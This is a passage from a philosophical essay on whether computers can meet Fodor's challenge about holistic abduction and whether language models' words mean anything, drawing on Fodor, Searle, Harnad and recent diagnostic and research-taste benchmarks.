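It is also hard to say what could count against the argument. Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can mimic or emulate relevance realization, at least superficially. If they count every success as mimicry, no success can refute them, which is acceptable for a claim about what relevance realization really is. But they also write that algorithms cannot solve problems outside their precoded rules, and they call it a pipe dream that purely algorithmic systems could "think and act like human beings". How a system acts can be observed, so each kind of open-ended job that a machine learns to do is evidence against that part of their claim, even if the machine is only mimicking relevance realization.

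In a blog review of *Naturalizing relevance realization*, one critic objects that Jaeger and colleagues think of computation only in terms of Turing machines and ordinary computer hardware. The critic argues that the circularity need not arise if we allow less conventional kinds of computation, such as networks of communicating automata, and ends by proposing that life is "a hypercomputational process", meaning one that exceeds what any Turing machine can compute. This would save the idea that life computes, but it wouldn't help AI, which today runs on ordinary computers. The critic also seems to accept more of the argument than necessary, since nobody has shown that picking out what is relevant requires more than a Turing machine.

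Jaeger and colleagues have restated the relevance problem so that it applies to every algorithm, but their version assumes, as the old one did not, that only a living thing can have a frame of its own. Better AI will not settle whether that assumption is true. The restated argument has little support as a forecast of what machines will fail to do.

### Wheels and legs

Dennett did not think that a working robot would end the discussion. Even if a robot using McCarthy's circumscription got about well in the real world, he doubted that its inner workings would tell us much about ours. He compared such a design to the wheel, a triumph of technology that hardly exists in nature. A "cognitive wheel" would be an elegant piece of engineering that does a job the mind does, but in a way no mind does.

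An LLM may be a cognitive wheel, a technology that does what a mind does but in a very different way. It scores each token against every token before it, while a person making a midnight snack doesn't seem to compare the mayonnaise with everything she has seen that evening. It also learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its way of handling relevance may still have something in common with ours, since people surely rely partly on learned associations too. But we can't infer how people think from an LLM's success.

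Dennett called the frame problem everyone's problem and credited AI with discovering it. Philosophers had not noticed that they needed to explain how a person remembers that the beer is no longer in the bottle once it is in the glass. LLMs have shown that a physical system can keep track of such changes without a list of rules. How people do it is still an open question, and for Fodor it was always the main one. He thought a computational theory of the mind could not answer it, and his reasons had more to do with how we choose between hypotheses than with how we keep track of cups and spoons.

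## Does the holism of abduction put it beyond every computer?

Abduction is reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that best explains it. Suppose a man comes to a clinic with a fever and a headache. Flu is going round, so the doctor suspects it. Then he mentions that he came back from Ghana ten days ago, and she orders a blood test for malaria. His symptoms haven't changed, but flu is no longer clearly the best explanation.

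She could not have deduced either diagnosis. Flu and malaria both cause fever and headaches, as do many other diseases, so she could reason faultlessly from everything she knows and still be wrong. A good diagnosis has to fit the symptoms, but many bad ones fit them too. She also prefers a diagnosis that is simple, such as one disease instead of three, and that doesn't force her to give up much else she believes.

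Fodor thought that this kind of reasoning marked the limit of the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is computation over symbols in the brain. He had done as much as anyone to establish the theory, and in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he still called it by far the best theory of cognition we have. But he wrote that it had not occurred to him that anyone could think it was a very large part of the truth.

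### Why the patient's address might matter

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor described two properties of the way people settle what to believe. One is that the process is isotropic, meaning that any belief is potentially relevant to any other. For example, the patient could have malaria without having been to Ghana. Mosquitoes sometimes travel in aeroplanes, and a few people who live near airports have caught malaria from them, so the man's address could bear on his diagnosis. A doctor who knows where he lives and how mosquitoes travel can connect the two facts, even though flight paths are not an obvious place to start when diagnosing a fever.

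Fodor also called belief fixation Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that evidence tests our beliefs together rather than one at a time. A process is Quinean if it responds to properties that depend on the whole set of beliefs, and abduction is holistic in this sense. Suppose the malaria test comes back negative. The doctor can drop the malaria hypothesis or doubt the test, and which is more reasonable depends on what she believes about the laboratory, how often early infections escape detection, and how well flu explains everything else. A doctor with different background beliefs could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same result.

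Fodor (1985) argued in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* that perception is different. You blink when a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, even if you are sure he would never hurt you. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after you have measured them. Fodor concluded that perception depends on modules, systems that draw inferences using only a limited store of their own information. A program with a small database can model a module fairly well, but it is a poor model of the doctor because nobody can say in advance which of her beliefs belong in the database.

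Fodor's evidence that ordinary thinking is holistic came mostly from science. Astronomers have used facts about chemistry to settle questions about stars, and scientists judge a theory partly by how it fits with everything else they believe. Fodor took scientific discovery to be everyday thought "writ large", and he added that we understand neither. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, complains that this is an analogy and that Fodor hardly looked at experiments on how people reason. The complaint is fair, because science is the work of many people over many years, who can look up what they have forgotten in journals and libraries. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may reason much less holistically than the medical profession does as a whole.

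### No wind tomorrow

Fodor's 2000 argument is about classical computation, the kind that symbolic AI uses. Samuels (2018) explains in *Classical Computational Models* that the symbols in a classical computation have meanings, but the algorithm works only on their form. For example, a child doing long division follows rules about digits, and the result is correct for numbers even if she never thinks about numbers.

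The same method works for some reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* gives the example of a thinker who believes that if John ran, then Mary swam, and who then learns that John ran. A machine can get from the symbols for these beliefs to the symbol for "Mary swam" by matching their shapes, without using their meanings. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Fodor thought this was the first remotely plausible account of how a mechanism could be rational, and he was probably right.

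The trick depends on what philosophers call syntax, the parts of a symbol and their arrangement. Syntax is local. Fodor compared it to spelling, since you don't have to look outside a word to see how it is spelled. His worry was that simplicity is not like spelling at all. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reconstruct his reasoning in ten steps and name it the Globality Argument. It can be shortened to seven:

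1. People respond to how simple or complicated a theory or plan is.
2. So what a single belief adds to the complexity of a theory or plan matters to thinking.
3. In a classical computation, a belief can affect thinking only through its syntax.
4. The syntax of a belief is the same whatever other beliefs surround it.
5. A feature that is the same in all surroundings can only add or subtract a constant amount of complexity.
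6. But the same belief can greatly complicate one plan and make almost no difference to another.
7. Therefore classical computation cannot account for this part of thinking.

Fodor illustrates the sixth step with the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This thought badly complicates your plans if you intended to sail to Chicago, but not if you intended to fly, drive or walk, even though the symbol for the thought has the same syntax in every case.

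Even if every step were right, the conclusion would be narrower than a claim about all computers. Fodor distinguished two versions of the computational theory of mind. E(CTM) holds that only a mental symbol's essential properties, the ones it has in every context, determine what it does in thinking. M(CTM) also lets the symbol's relations to other symbols count. The argument is against E(CTM). Fodor did not think M(CTM) could save classical computation, because classical operations work on a symbol's parts, not on its relations to anything outside it.

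Fodor's subject was also the human mind. He wrote in the book's introduction that artificial intelligence was "supposed to be about engineering, not about science". And he was a physicalist, who thought that mental states depend entirely on physical ones. If a computer could simulate a brain neuron by neuron, each step would depend only on local properties of the symbols it processed. The Globality Argument would then imply only that those symbols are not themselves the thoughts, not that the simulated brain would be bad at diagnosis. The argument therefore can't show that abduction is beyond every computer. Fodor himself allowed that somebody might fix the situation eventually, though not soon and "not with the tools that we currently have in hand".

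According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor also criticised attempts to handle abduction with neural networks in the same book, to support his claim that nobody had any idea what could replace classical models. He had long held that associationism, the older view that thoughts follow one another because experience has linked them, could not explain why thinking so often leads from truths to further truths. He and Zenon Pylyshyn had also argued that neural networks fail to explain how thoughts share parts.

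Just letting mental symbols change with their surroundings does not help much either. Ludwig and Schneider explain why a classical theory cannot allow this. We want to say what difference the belief that there will be no wind makes to a sailor and to a pilot. If their different plans made the sailor's symbol and the pilot's symbol different types, they would not share a single belief whose effects the theory could describe, so a theory of thinking has to let the same belief occur alongside different mental states.

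### The same contribution with different results

Ludwig and Schneider think the argument goes wrong at the fifth step, and they call it self-defeating because Fodor's own definition of simplicity exposes the mistake. He defined the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory you add it to. A property that does this for every theory can't vary from one theory to the next, so the simplicity of a belief is constant by definition. But according to the sixth step, its effects vary. A constant property can therefore have varying effects, which contradicts the fifth step.

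They offer a comparison with mass. Adding a gram to the Moon hardly changes its size, but adding a gram to a star on the brink of collapse may change its size enormously. The gram's mass is the same in both cases, but its effect depends on what was already there.

A small program shows how this works for the sailing trip. It stores each plan as a list of steps, with the condition that each step requires. "Sail to Chicago" requires wind, and "fly to Chicago" requires an open airport. When the program receives the sentence "no wind tomorrow", it finds any step whose condition the sentence contradicts and replaces it with a workaround. Here it replaces "sail to Chicago" with three steps: hire a motor, buy fuel, and motor to Chicago. If we measure complexity by the number of steps, the sentence adds two steps to the sailing plan and none to the flying plan. The program processes symbols only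 by their form, but it uses all the relevant symbols, not just the new sentence.

Fodor had seen the distinction. He discussed how adding the sentence "John loves Mary" affects whether a text has an odd or even number of words. A text of ten words becomes one of thirteen, which is odd, and a text of eleven becomes one of fourteen, which is even. He correctly said that the sentence contributes three words each time and that only the result depends on context. But he refused to extend this to simplicity because, he argued, thoughts don't contribute the same degree of complexity to every theory. This argument again seems to be about the result rather than the contribution.

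Perhaps he meant instead that a belief has a complexity of its own, of the same kind as a theory's, and that the two must add up like weights. Ludwig and Schneider refute this version too, with an example in which a figure's complexity is the number of its sides. Two squares in a row form a rectangle with four sides. Adding a third square on top of one end makes an L with six sides, and adding a fourth in the notch makes a large square with four. Each added square has four sides of its own, yet the third makes the figure more complicated and the fourth makes it simpler.

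Wilson gives a different argument against the premise about locality. The shapes "A" and "if A then B" lead to the shape "B" only in a system that has a rule to that effect. So whether a feature of a symbol matters to a computation depends on the system around it, not only on the symbol itself. He also points out that norms of rationality don't necessarily describe how people think. Even if simplicity is part of what makes a belief rational, it doesn't follow that people's minds measure it.

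None of this proves that the mind is a classical computer, which Ludwig and Schneider say is an empirical question. They think an explanation by constant properties is more likely, because otherwise some basic law of psychology would have to mention a symbol's relations to other symbols and have no deeper explanation. Kepler's laws mention planets, and being a planet is relational, but physicists later explained those laws by others that don't mention planets. This induction from physics to psychology can be disputed, but Fodor's argument that classical computation cannot, even in principle, model abduction seems to me to have failed on its own terms.

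### From impossible to expensive

The sailing program had only two plans and one piece of news, but a person has an unknown and vast number of beliefs. If the program must compare the news with all of them, the relevance problem returns. Ludwig and Schneider insist that this problem is separate from globality. According to the Globality Argument, no amount of classical computing would suffice, because the information is not in the syntax. The relevance problem is how to find the information in time, given that it is there. Ludwig and Schneider regard this as a research puzzle. They think past failures may justify some pessimism about it, but not giving up without trying. Schneider argues similarly in *Yes, it does*, her reply to Fodor's book, where she calls globality a "non-problem" and relevance a serious issue that does not justify Fodor's pessimism.

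Checking a large set of beliefs for consistency can take an enormous amount of computation. Ten thousand beliefs form about fifty million pairs, and checking every pair isn't enough, because beliefs can be consistent two at a time and still clash as a group. For example, suppose Ann and Ben gave separate samples. Any two of the statements "The laboratory tested only one sample on Tuesday", "It tested Ann's on Tuesday" and "It tested Ben's on Tuesday" can be true together, but all three can't. A program that examined every possible group of just a hundred beliefs would have to check $2^{100}$ groups, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

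Finding the best explanation is intractable in general, but people don't always find it, and Fodor never claimed that they do. Guerzhoy therefore classifies Fodor's complaint as a conjecture that human-level thinking may be intractable, not as a proof. A machine that settles for a good explanation most of the time is solving a different problem, and worst-case results about finding the best explanation don't tell us how hard that problem is. Brains also manage with a limited number of cells and about a second or two, so whatever they do can't require $10^{30}$ steps.

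Samuels's account of classical models clarifies what they require, although it doesn't weaken the Globality Argument. He points out that a classical mind need not be a literal Turing machine, as people often picture it, reading its tape one square at a time with only one possible next move. Classical models nearly always include a memory with addresses, so a program can retrieve what it has stored under "wind" without searching through everything else. They can also carry out many operations at once and use chance, for instance by trying out a random sample of hypotheses. Samuels also defends the classical approach because a model that runs as a program has to specify every operation, which critics tend to forget. Its designer therefore can't rely on an unexplained intelligence inside the model to do the work.

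Other defenders conceded more. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker replied that he had claimed the mind is a computational system, whereas Fodor had attacked the claim that it has the architecture of a Turing machine. In *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, Clarke tried to explain abduction within massive modularity, the hypothesis that even higher thought is the work of many specialised systems. Fodor argued at length against such proposals. The difficulty is that an explanation may need knowledge from more than one system. For example, tracing a fever to a mosquito that stowed away on a plane takes knowledge of both diseases and air travel, and if separate systems held that knowledge, something would have to combine it.

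By the early 2000s the in-principle argument was weak, but the practical challenge was still fairly strong. Nobody had a program that could weigh an arbitrary hypothesis against everything it knew, and it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would build one soon. Many people who rejected Fodor's reasoning had no better alternative to offer.

### What changes in a transformer

A transformer seems like an ideal reply to Fodor, because attention makes its representations change with context. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model can link "it" to "class". By the later layers, the vector for "wind" in a text about sailing will differ from the one in a text about flying.

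Whether this escapes Fodor's premise depends on which vector we count as the symbol. If we count the starting vector, the symbol is the same in every text, much like a spelling. In an invented example, the first layer turns the token "windless" into a value with 4 units of "trouble". A later token in a sailing plan might give that value a weight of 0.7 and receive 2.8 units, while one in a flying plan might give it a weight of 0.05 and receive 0.2. The value is constant but its effect varies, as Ludwig and Schneider said could happen with a constant property. On this reading, the transformer still fits the premise about local symbols and shows that the premise was harmless.

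If we count the later vectors as the symbols, then the symbols depend on context, and the transformer is closer to M(CTM) than to anything classical. The old difficulty then returns, because we need a sense in which the sailor's text and the pilot's contain the same thought. Experiments reported by Millière and Buckner suggest there may be one. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The vectors in those sentences differed in many ways, but the researchers could still find and remove a common component. However, the distinction between singular and plural is very different from a belief about tomorrow's weather.

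A computer running a transformer multiplies and adds numerals, and each of those operations is local. The system can therefore respond to an entire text although no single step does. Fodor could fairly have replied that he never denied this. He wanted to know how a thought could have the right influence on other thoughts, and the multiplication of numerals does not explain that, any more than the chemistry of neurons does. The transformer at least partly meets his challenge as a piece of engineering, but it mostly leaves the challenge unaddressed as a theory of the human mind.

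It is also unclear what in a language model would count as the whole system of beliefs. The context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, may not include the patient's address, and most of what bears on the diagnosis, such as the fact that malaria causes fevers, is usually in the weights. The context window is isotropic only in a limited way, in that any earlier token can affect any later one.

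The weights come closer to a body of background belief, since every computation uses them, but unlike a person's beliefs, they don't change when a chatbot is told something new. A doctor who learns that the laboratory mixed up its samples on Tuesday may revise her opinion of a dozen patients and remember to distrust Tuesday's results next month. A chatbot told the same thing can reconsider the diagnosis under discussion, but it will have no record of the mix-up in a new conversation unless the system has saved a note and retrieves it. Even within one conversation, the model doesn't revise the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, so the news affects only later computations.

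A context window is not a whole belief system. The window and the weights together form a somewhat lopsided one, which can draw on a wide range of information but is poor at lasting revision. But machines should be compared with people as they are. Philosophers including Peter Carruthers and Dan Sperber deny that ordinary abduction is sensitive to the whole of anyone's beliefs, and a doctor's forgetting to ask about foreign travel is some evidence for their view. If holism is an ideal that people only approach, a machine's falling short of it doesn't show that the machine can't do abduction.

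### Diagnosing patients, choosing experiments and judging proposals

There are now good data on medical diagnosis, the example at the start. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The study compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests.

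| Type of case | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Even with reference materials, the physicians got only slightly more than a third of the very hard cases right. Generalists would normally refer such patients to a specialist, so the 47-point gap doesn't mean that the system outperforms medicine as a whole. The 33-point gap on the emergency cases is more informative because those cases are closer to what a generalist sees.

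The design avoids an objection to Oka's city-guide test, where the models received ten facts and sorted them, because here the system had to work out which facts to ask for. A simulated case is still easier than a clinic in one respect, because whoever prepares it decides what there is to find out. A question about the flight path over the patient's house gets a useful reply only if the case provides for one. The result is therefore limited as evidence that a machine can take any fact whatever into account. But inferring the best explanation from scattered symptoms is abduction, and a machine did it much better than trained people did.

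Fodor took science as his model of abduction, and much of the skill in science lies in knowing which hypotheses are worth testing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The AI model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

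Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. Models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, the models of that month were at roughly a quarter of the experts' level. If the limit followed from the nature of computation, we should not see results like these. However, the test has only eight problems, all from AI research, where experiments are often quick to run. Geologists and historians have to choose between hypotheses with much less help from experiments.

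The results are quite different where no experiment settles the matter. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

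Sixty per cent of 92 is about 55 pairs, where a guesser would expect 46. The standard deviation for a guesser is

$$\sqrt{92 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 4.8$$

so the best model was not quite two standard deviations above guessing. That is weak evidence of any skill at all. The shortfall from 77 per cent is larger and harder to put down to luck. As for the score below chance, a small deficit would mean nothing with so few pairs, while a large one would mean that the model reliably preferred what the experts rejected. That would be a disagreement, and a rather interesting one, more than an inability.

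These results give some support to anyone who shares Fodor's suspicions. To judge a research proposal, you have to consider what others have tried, what is likely to go wrong, and whether the result would matter to anyone, and no list of criteria covers it. The newer models did no better either, in a year when AI was improving at nearly everything else. But holism by itself doesn't explain the pattern, since diagnosis is holistic too. A more ordinary explanation is that developers can train a model on diagnoses and experiments because someone eventually finds out the right answer, whereas hardly anyone finds out which of two proposals would have been better. If so, the trouble lies in the available feedback, and people, who by the estimate agree with the labels only about three-quarters of the time, have some of the same trouble. (AI's recent proofs in mathematics don't bear on this, because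 a computer can check each step of a proof.)

The claim that abduction is beyond every computer is false as a claim about what machines can do. Some kinds of abduction remain hard for machines, and it is not yet clear why.

### Knowing that it works and knowing how

Fodor would probably have been unmoved by the medical results. He said of thinking that draws on everything we believe that "we deeply do not understand it", and Wilson sums up his position as a mock law: the more global a psychological process is, the less chance anyone has of understanding it. A machine that does well at diagnosis refutes this law only if we understand how the machine does it and people do it in the same way.

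Neither condition holds at present. Rey, in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (2018), notes that AI largely aims to build machines that solve problems normally requiring intelligence, whether or not they solve them as we do. MAI-DxO may be what Dennett called a cognitive wheel, and reach a correct diagnosis for reasons that would never occur to a physician. The diagnosis may also be correct for bad reasons. Millière and Buckner stress that a good score is only defeasible evidence of competence, since a model can exploit shallow patterns that happen to correlate with the right answers. They add that a bad score is not conclusive either.

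Researchers can go further with machines by using mechanistic interpretability. They look for the circuit, the part of a network that causes a particular behaviour, and test their account by interfering with it. Millière and Buckner describe circuits that researchers have identified for grammatical tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Finding a circuit for preferring the simpler of two diagnoses would be a much bigger discovery. Researchers might learn, for example, that the model has no general measure of simplicity and relies on thousands of learned associations that usually favour simple explanations. That would be the sort of explanation Fodor thought we lacked, though it would apply only to the model.

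Even a model that fails as an account of human thought would have some value for psychology. Samuels mentions that it can answer a "how-possibly" question by showing one way in which a physical system could have the ability. In 2000 nobody could point to such a system for abduction, apart from people. Large language models now give psychologists a second example, which they can inspect and alter in ways that no one could try on a doctor. They would then have to find out whether a doctor does anything similar. If they ask her why she thought of malaria, she will say that the patient had been to Ghana. That's a good reason, but she can't tell them how that fact came to mind when so many others she knew about him did not.

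## Can a system trained on text mean anything by its words?

A doctor who says "Ghana" while giving a diagnosis is talking about a country in West Africa. Some philosophers deny that a chatbot giving the same diagnosis is talking about anything when it uses the word. In their view, its words mean something only to the people who read them, as letters in alphabet soup would if they happened to spell "Ghana". This is a constitutive claim, but people who make it have often added testable predictions about what such a machine would get wrong.

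### The man in the room

John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. His immediate target was Roger Schank's programs, which used scripts to answer questions about short stories. Such a program could take a story about a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, and answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger. Some people concluded that the program understood the story.

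Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in stories and questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the ones the rulebook specifies. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the stories, the questions or his own answers.

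A computer running a program also handles symbols by their form alone. Searle therefore argued that if following the program doesn't make the man understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either. The argument doesn't depend on what the rules are, so it applies to any architecture. Searle's man could even run an LLM by hand, though a model with $10^{11}$ weights needs roughly $2 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications and additions per token, which would take him more than 6,000 years at one per second.

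According to the systems reply, nobody should expect the man to understand Chinese, because he is only part of the system. The whole system, made up of the man, the rulebook and his notes, might understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know any Chinese.

This answer assumes that if anything in the man's head understood Chinese, he would know. But suppose he memorised a rulebook for chess in which numbers stand for the pieces and squares, and nobody told him what it was for. He could beat strong players without knowing that he was playing a game, so his own report would be a poor guide to whether any chess was going on. What he says in English about his Chinese may be just as unreliable. The system may still not understand Chinese, but we can't find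 out by asking the man.

Searle's argument also comes close to ruling out understanding in people. No single neuron in his head understood English, yet he did. He replied that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that a program doesn't have those powers merely by being a program. He left it to biologists to discover what the powers are.

The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot, with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for. Searle answered that, without the man in the room knowing it, some of the symbols he receives might come from a camera and some of those he hands out might drive motors, and he would still understand no more than before. Searle also noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes that running the right program is not enough, and that meaning also needs causal links to the world.

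### A Chinese dictionary and nothing else

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned those links into a research problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. The problem is to explain what connects a system's symbols to the things they are about, without relying on a human interpreter. He asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who already speaks English might just manage it, as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts, because she knows what people tend to write about. Someone with no language at all would look up one string of shapes, find only another string to look up, and continue without end.

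The words in symbolic programs seemed to have meaning only because people interpreted them. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world. Winograd had linked the word "block" to the simulated blocks, but those blocks were also symbols in the computer, and someone still had to interpret them as standing for solid objects.

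Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, stress how much Harnad's symbol grounding problem differs from Searle's argument. Searle was concerned with understanding, and his argument covered every kind of program, including neural networks. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning in themselves, targeted only symbolic AI, and thought the problem could be solved. He proposed a hybrid system that would store iconic representations, which preserve the shapes that objects project onto its sensors, and categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish, say, horses from other things. Neural networks looked well suited to learning both. Once these representations connected "horse" and "stripes" to its sensors, the system could learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and recognise the first zebra it encountered.

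Harnad and his colleagues later worked out how many words a learner has to ground directly. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", nobody can learn either word from the definitions alone, but a child who has learned "big" from big things can then learn "small" from its definition. They looked for the smallest set of words that would break every such circle in a real dictionary. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, estimates that this set contains around 1,000 words. A person who has learned those by seeing and handling things could in principle learn all the others from definitions.

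The grounding problem began as an objection to one design, along with a suggestion for a better one. It became a problem for neural networks only when engineers trained very large ones on text alone.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller, whose prediction about sums was refuted by GPT-3, made their case in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

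The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can get by with the kind of praise B used to send. But when a bear chases A and she asks for help, with only some sticks to hand, the octopus can't tell her what to do because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. The octopus in their thought experiment observes only the expressions. They argued that, however long it listens, it has nothing from which to learn what speakers intend, and that the same is true of a language model trained only on text.

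Bender and Koller's bear example has not held up as a prediction. A chatbot asked how to fend off a bear with some sticks gives advice about as good as anyone's. A defender of the argument can fairly object that the octopus overheard only two castaways, while an LLM has read a great deal about bears by people who knew them. But Bender and Koller meant their conclusion to hold for any amount of text, and enough text contains most of what an adviser needs, including what coconuts weigh and how catapults fail. An LLM can't learn from text what nobody has written down, such as which stair in your house creaks, but a human adviser at the other end of a cable wouldn't know that either.

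That leaves the argument about meaning. Three replies to it are worth keeping apart, because they don't support the same conclusion.

### Reference at second hand

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this in the 1970s with externalist theories of reference. On these theories, someone names a thing, others pick up the word from her, and a chain of use connects later speakers to the thing itself, even if they know little about it. Plenty of people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, and some believe that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, but they are still talking about Feynman and Einstein. If they weren't, the belief about the bomb couldn't be a mistake about Einstein.

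Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024, as Millière and Buckner describe it, that ignorance and error needn't stop an LLM from referring to things, since they don't stop people. The model gets its words from people who already used them to refer, and its words may refer to the same things if the model counts as part of the linguistic community.

But Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use a name as the people she learned it from did, and it is not clear that an LLM intends anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* extends this objection to expressions that can refer to different things on different occasions. If a friend writes that she is sitting by the bank, her intention determines whether "the bank" refers to the side of a river or a place that keeps money. If an LLM writes the same sentence with no such intention, nothing determines which of the two it refers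 to.

Millière and Buckner survey several ways around this. Koch argues that training an LLM to continue past usage takes the place of the intentions Kripke required. Pepp drops the requirement for intentions and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Lederman and Mahowald treat LLMs somewhat like libraries, whose contents have meaning because people wrote them, but they raise a problem for their own view. An LLM can make a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for one part of it. Nobody has used that name before, so the LLM can't have inherited its reference. They suggest that the model has an intention to name that part if crediting it with one best explains its behaviour.

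The externalist reply is good, but it proves less than it may seem to. The word "Paris" in a printed guidebook refers to Paris, unlike the same letters arranged by chance, and a sentence in the guidebook can be false about Paris. A chatbot's sentences can have at least that much meaning. But nobody thinks a guidebook has internal processes that are about Paris, and the reply gives no reason to think an LLM has them.

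### Meaning from the company words keep

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. They pointed to concepts such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful although they have no obvious object to refer to. Someone who grasps "perpetual motion machine" knows that it would need no fuel, that inventors keep proposing one, and that it would violate the laws of physics. People's writing reflects these connections, so a model can learn them from text.

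This conceptual-role theory fits some words well. Anyone who infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and infers each of those from the combined sentence, fully understands "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an LLM could master "and" in this way, but not "dog". The problem is that a pattern of relations fits more than one set of things. "X is taller than Y, and Y is taller than Z" can be true of three sisters or three mountains. More sentences narrow the choice, but they only add relations between words, and it is hard to see how those relations alone could determine what the words refer to.

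Millière and Buckner list further problems with the theory. If every connection contributes to a word's meaning, any new belief could change the meaning of every word. Ned Block's influential version of the theory also requires a concept to mediate between what a creature senses and what it does, and a text-only model doesn't sense or act in any straightforward way.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) tries to combine this reply with the externalist one. It argues that people's use of words for things leaves traces in how the words relate to one another, and that training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. If so, the relations are about horses, rather than some other set of things with the same pattern, because horses helped to produce them. This helps with the sisters and the mountains, but only by bringing in causes and history, which the pure conceptual-role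 theory was supposed to do without.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on causes and history. They call their subject the vector grounding problem, because LLMs compute with vectors where SHRDLU used symbols. They ask whether any of an LLM's internal states are about the world, regardless of how people interpret them, rather than whether the LLM understands anything. They answer with a theory that philosophers developed for animals.

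According to this theory, a representation must first carry information about what it represents. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But carrying information isn't enough, since every effect carries information about its cause. Information alone also leaves no room for error. Suppose a nerve cell in a frog fires at flies and occasionally at bees. If the cell's firing meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong.

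Selection makes error possible. Frogs have this cell because it helped their ancestors catch flies, just as we have hearts because hearts pumped our ancestors' blood. The cell's function is therefore to indicate flies, and it fails at that function when it fires at a bee. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of the paper, sets two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must have the right causal and informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

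LLMs fairly easily meet the requirement that their words carry information about the world. People who had seen fires wrote the text about fire, so the statistics of the text reflect what fires are like. An LLM's connection to fire depends on other people, but so does our own connection to uranium, which most of us have only heard or read about.

Selection is harder. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting tokens, which at first sight could select only for states that track text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on what happens next, when developers train the model on human preferences. They use the example of direct preference optimisation. Human judges see two answers to a question and pick the more accurate one, $a$, over the other, $b$. The training then adjusts the weights to reduce

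$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}-\log\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, and $p_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as $a$ becomes more probable and $b$ less probable.

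When asked to choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the judges pick "Canberra" because it is the capital. Whatever inside the network leads to that answer therefore survives because it fits the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this gives it the function of tracking those facts. Occasional mistakes don't disqualify a model, just as they don't disqualify the frog.

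The formula also shows how weak the connection is, because it contains nothing about Australia. Facts about the world affect training only through the judges' choice of which answer to call $a$. If the judges had preferred "Sydney", the same arithmetic would have trained the model to say "Sydney".

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's words mean anything, when the model was already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since a frog's nerve cell has meaning without being impressive.

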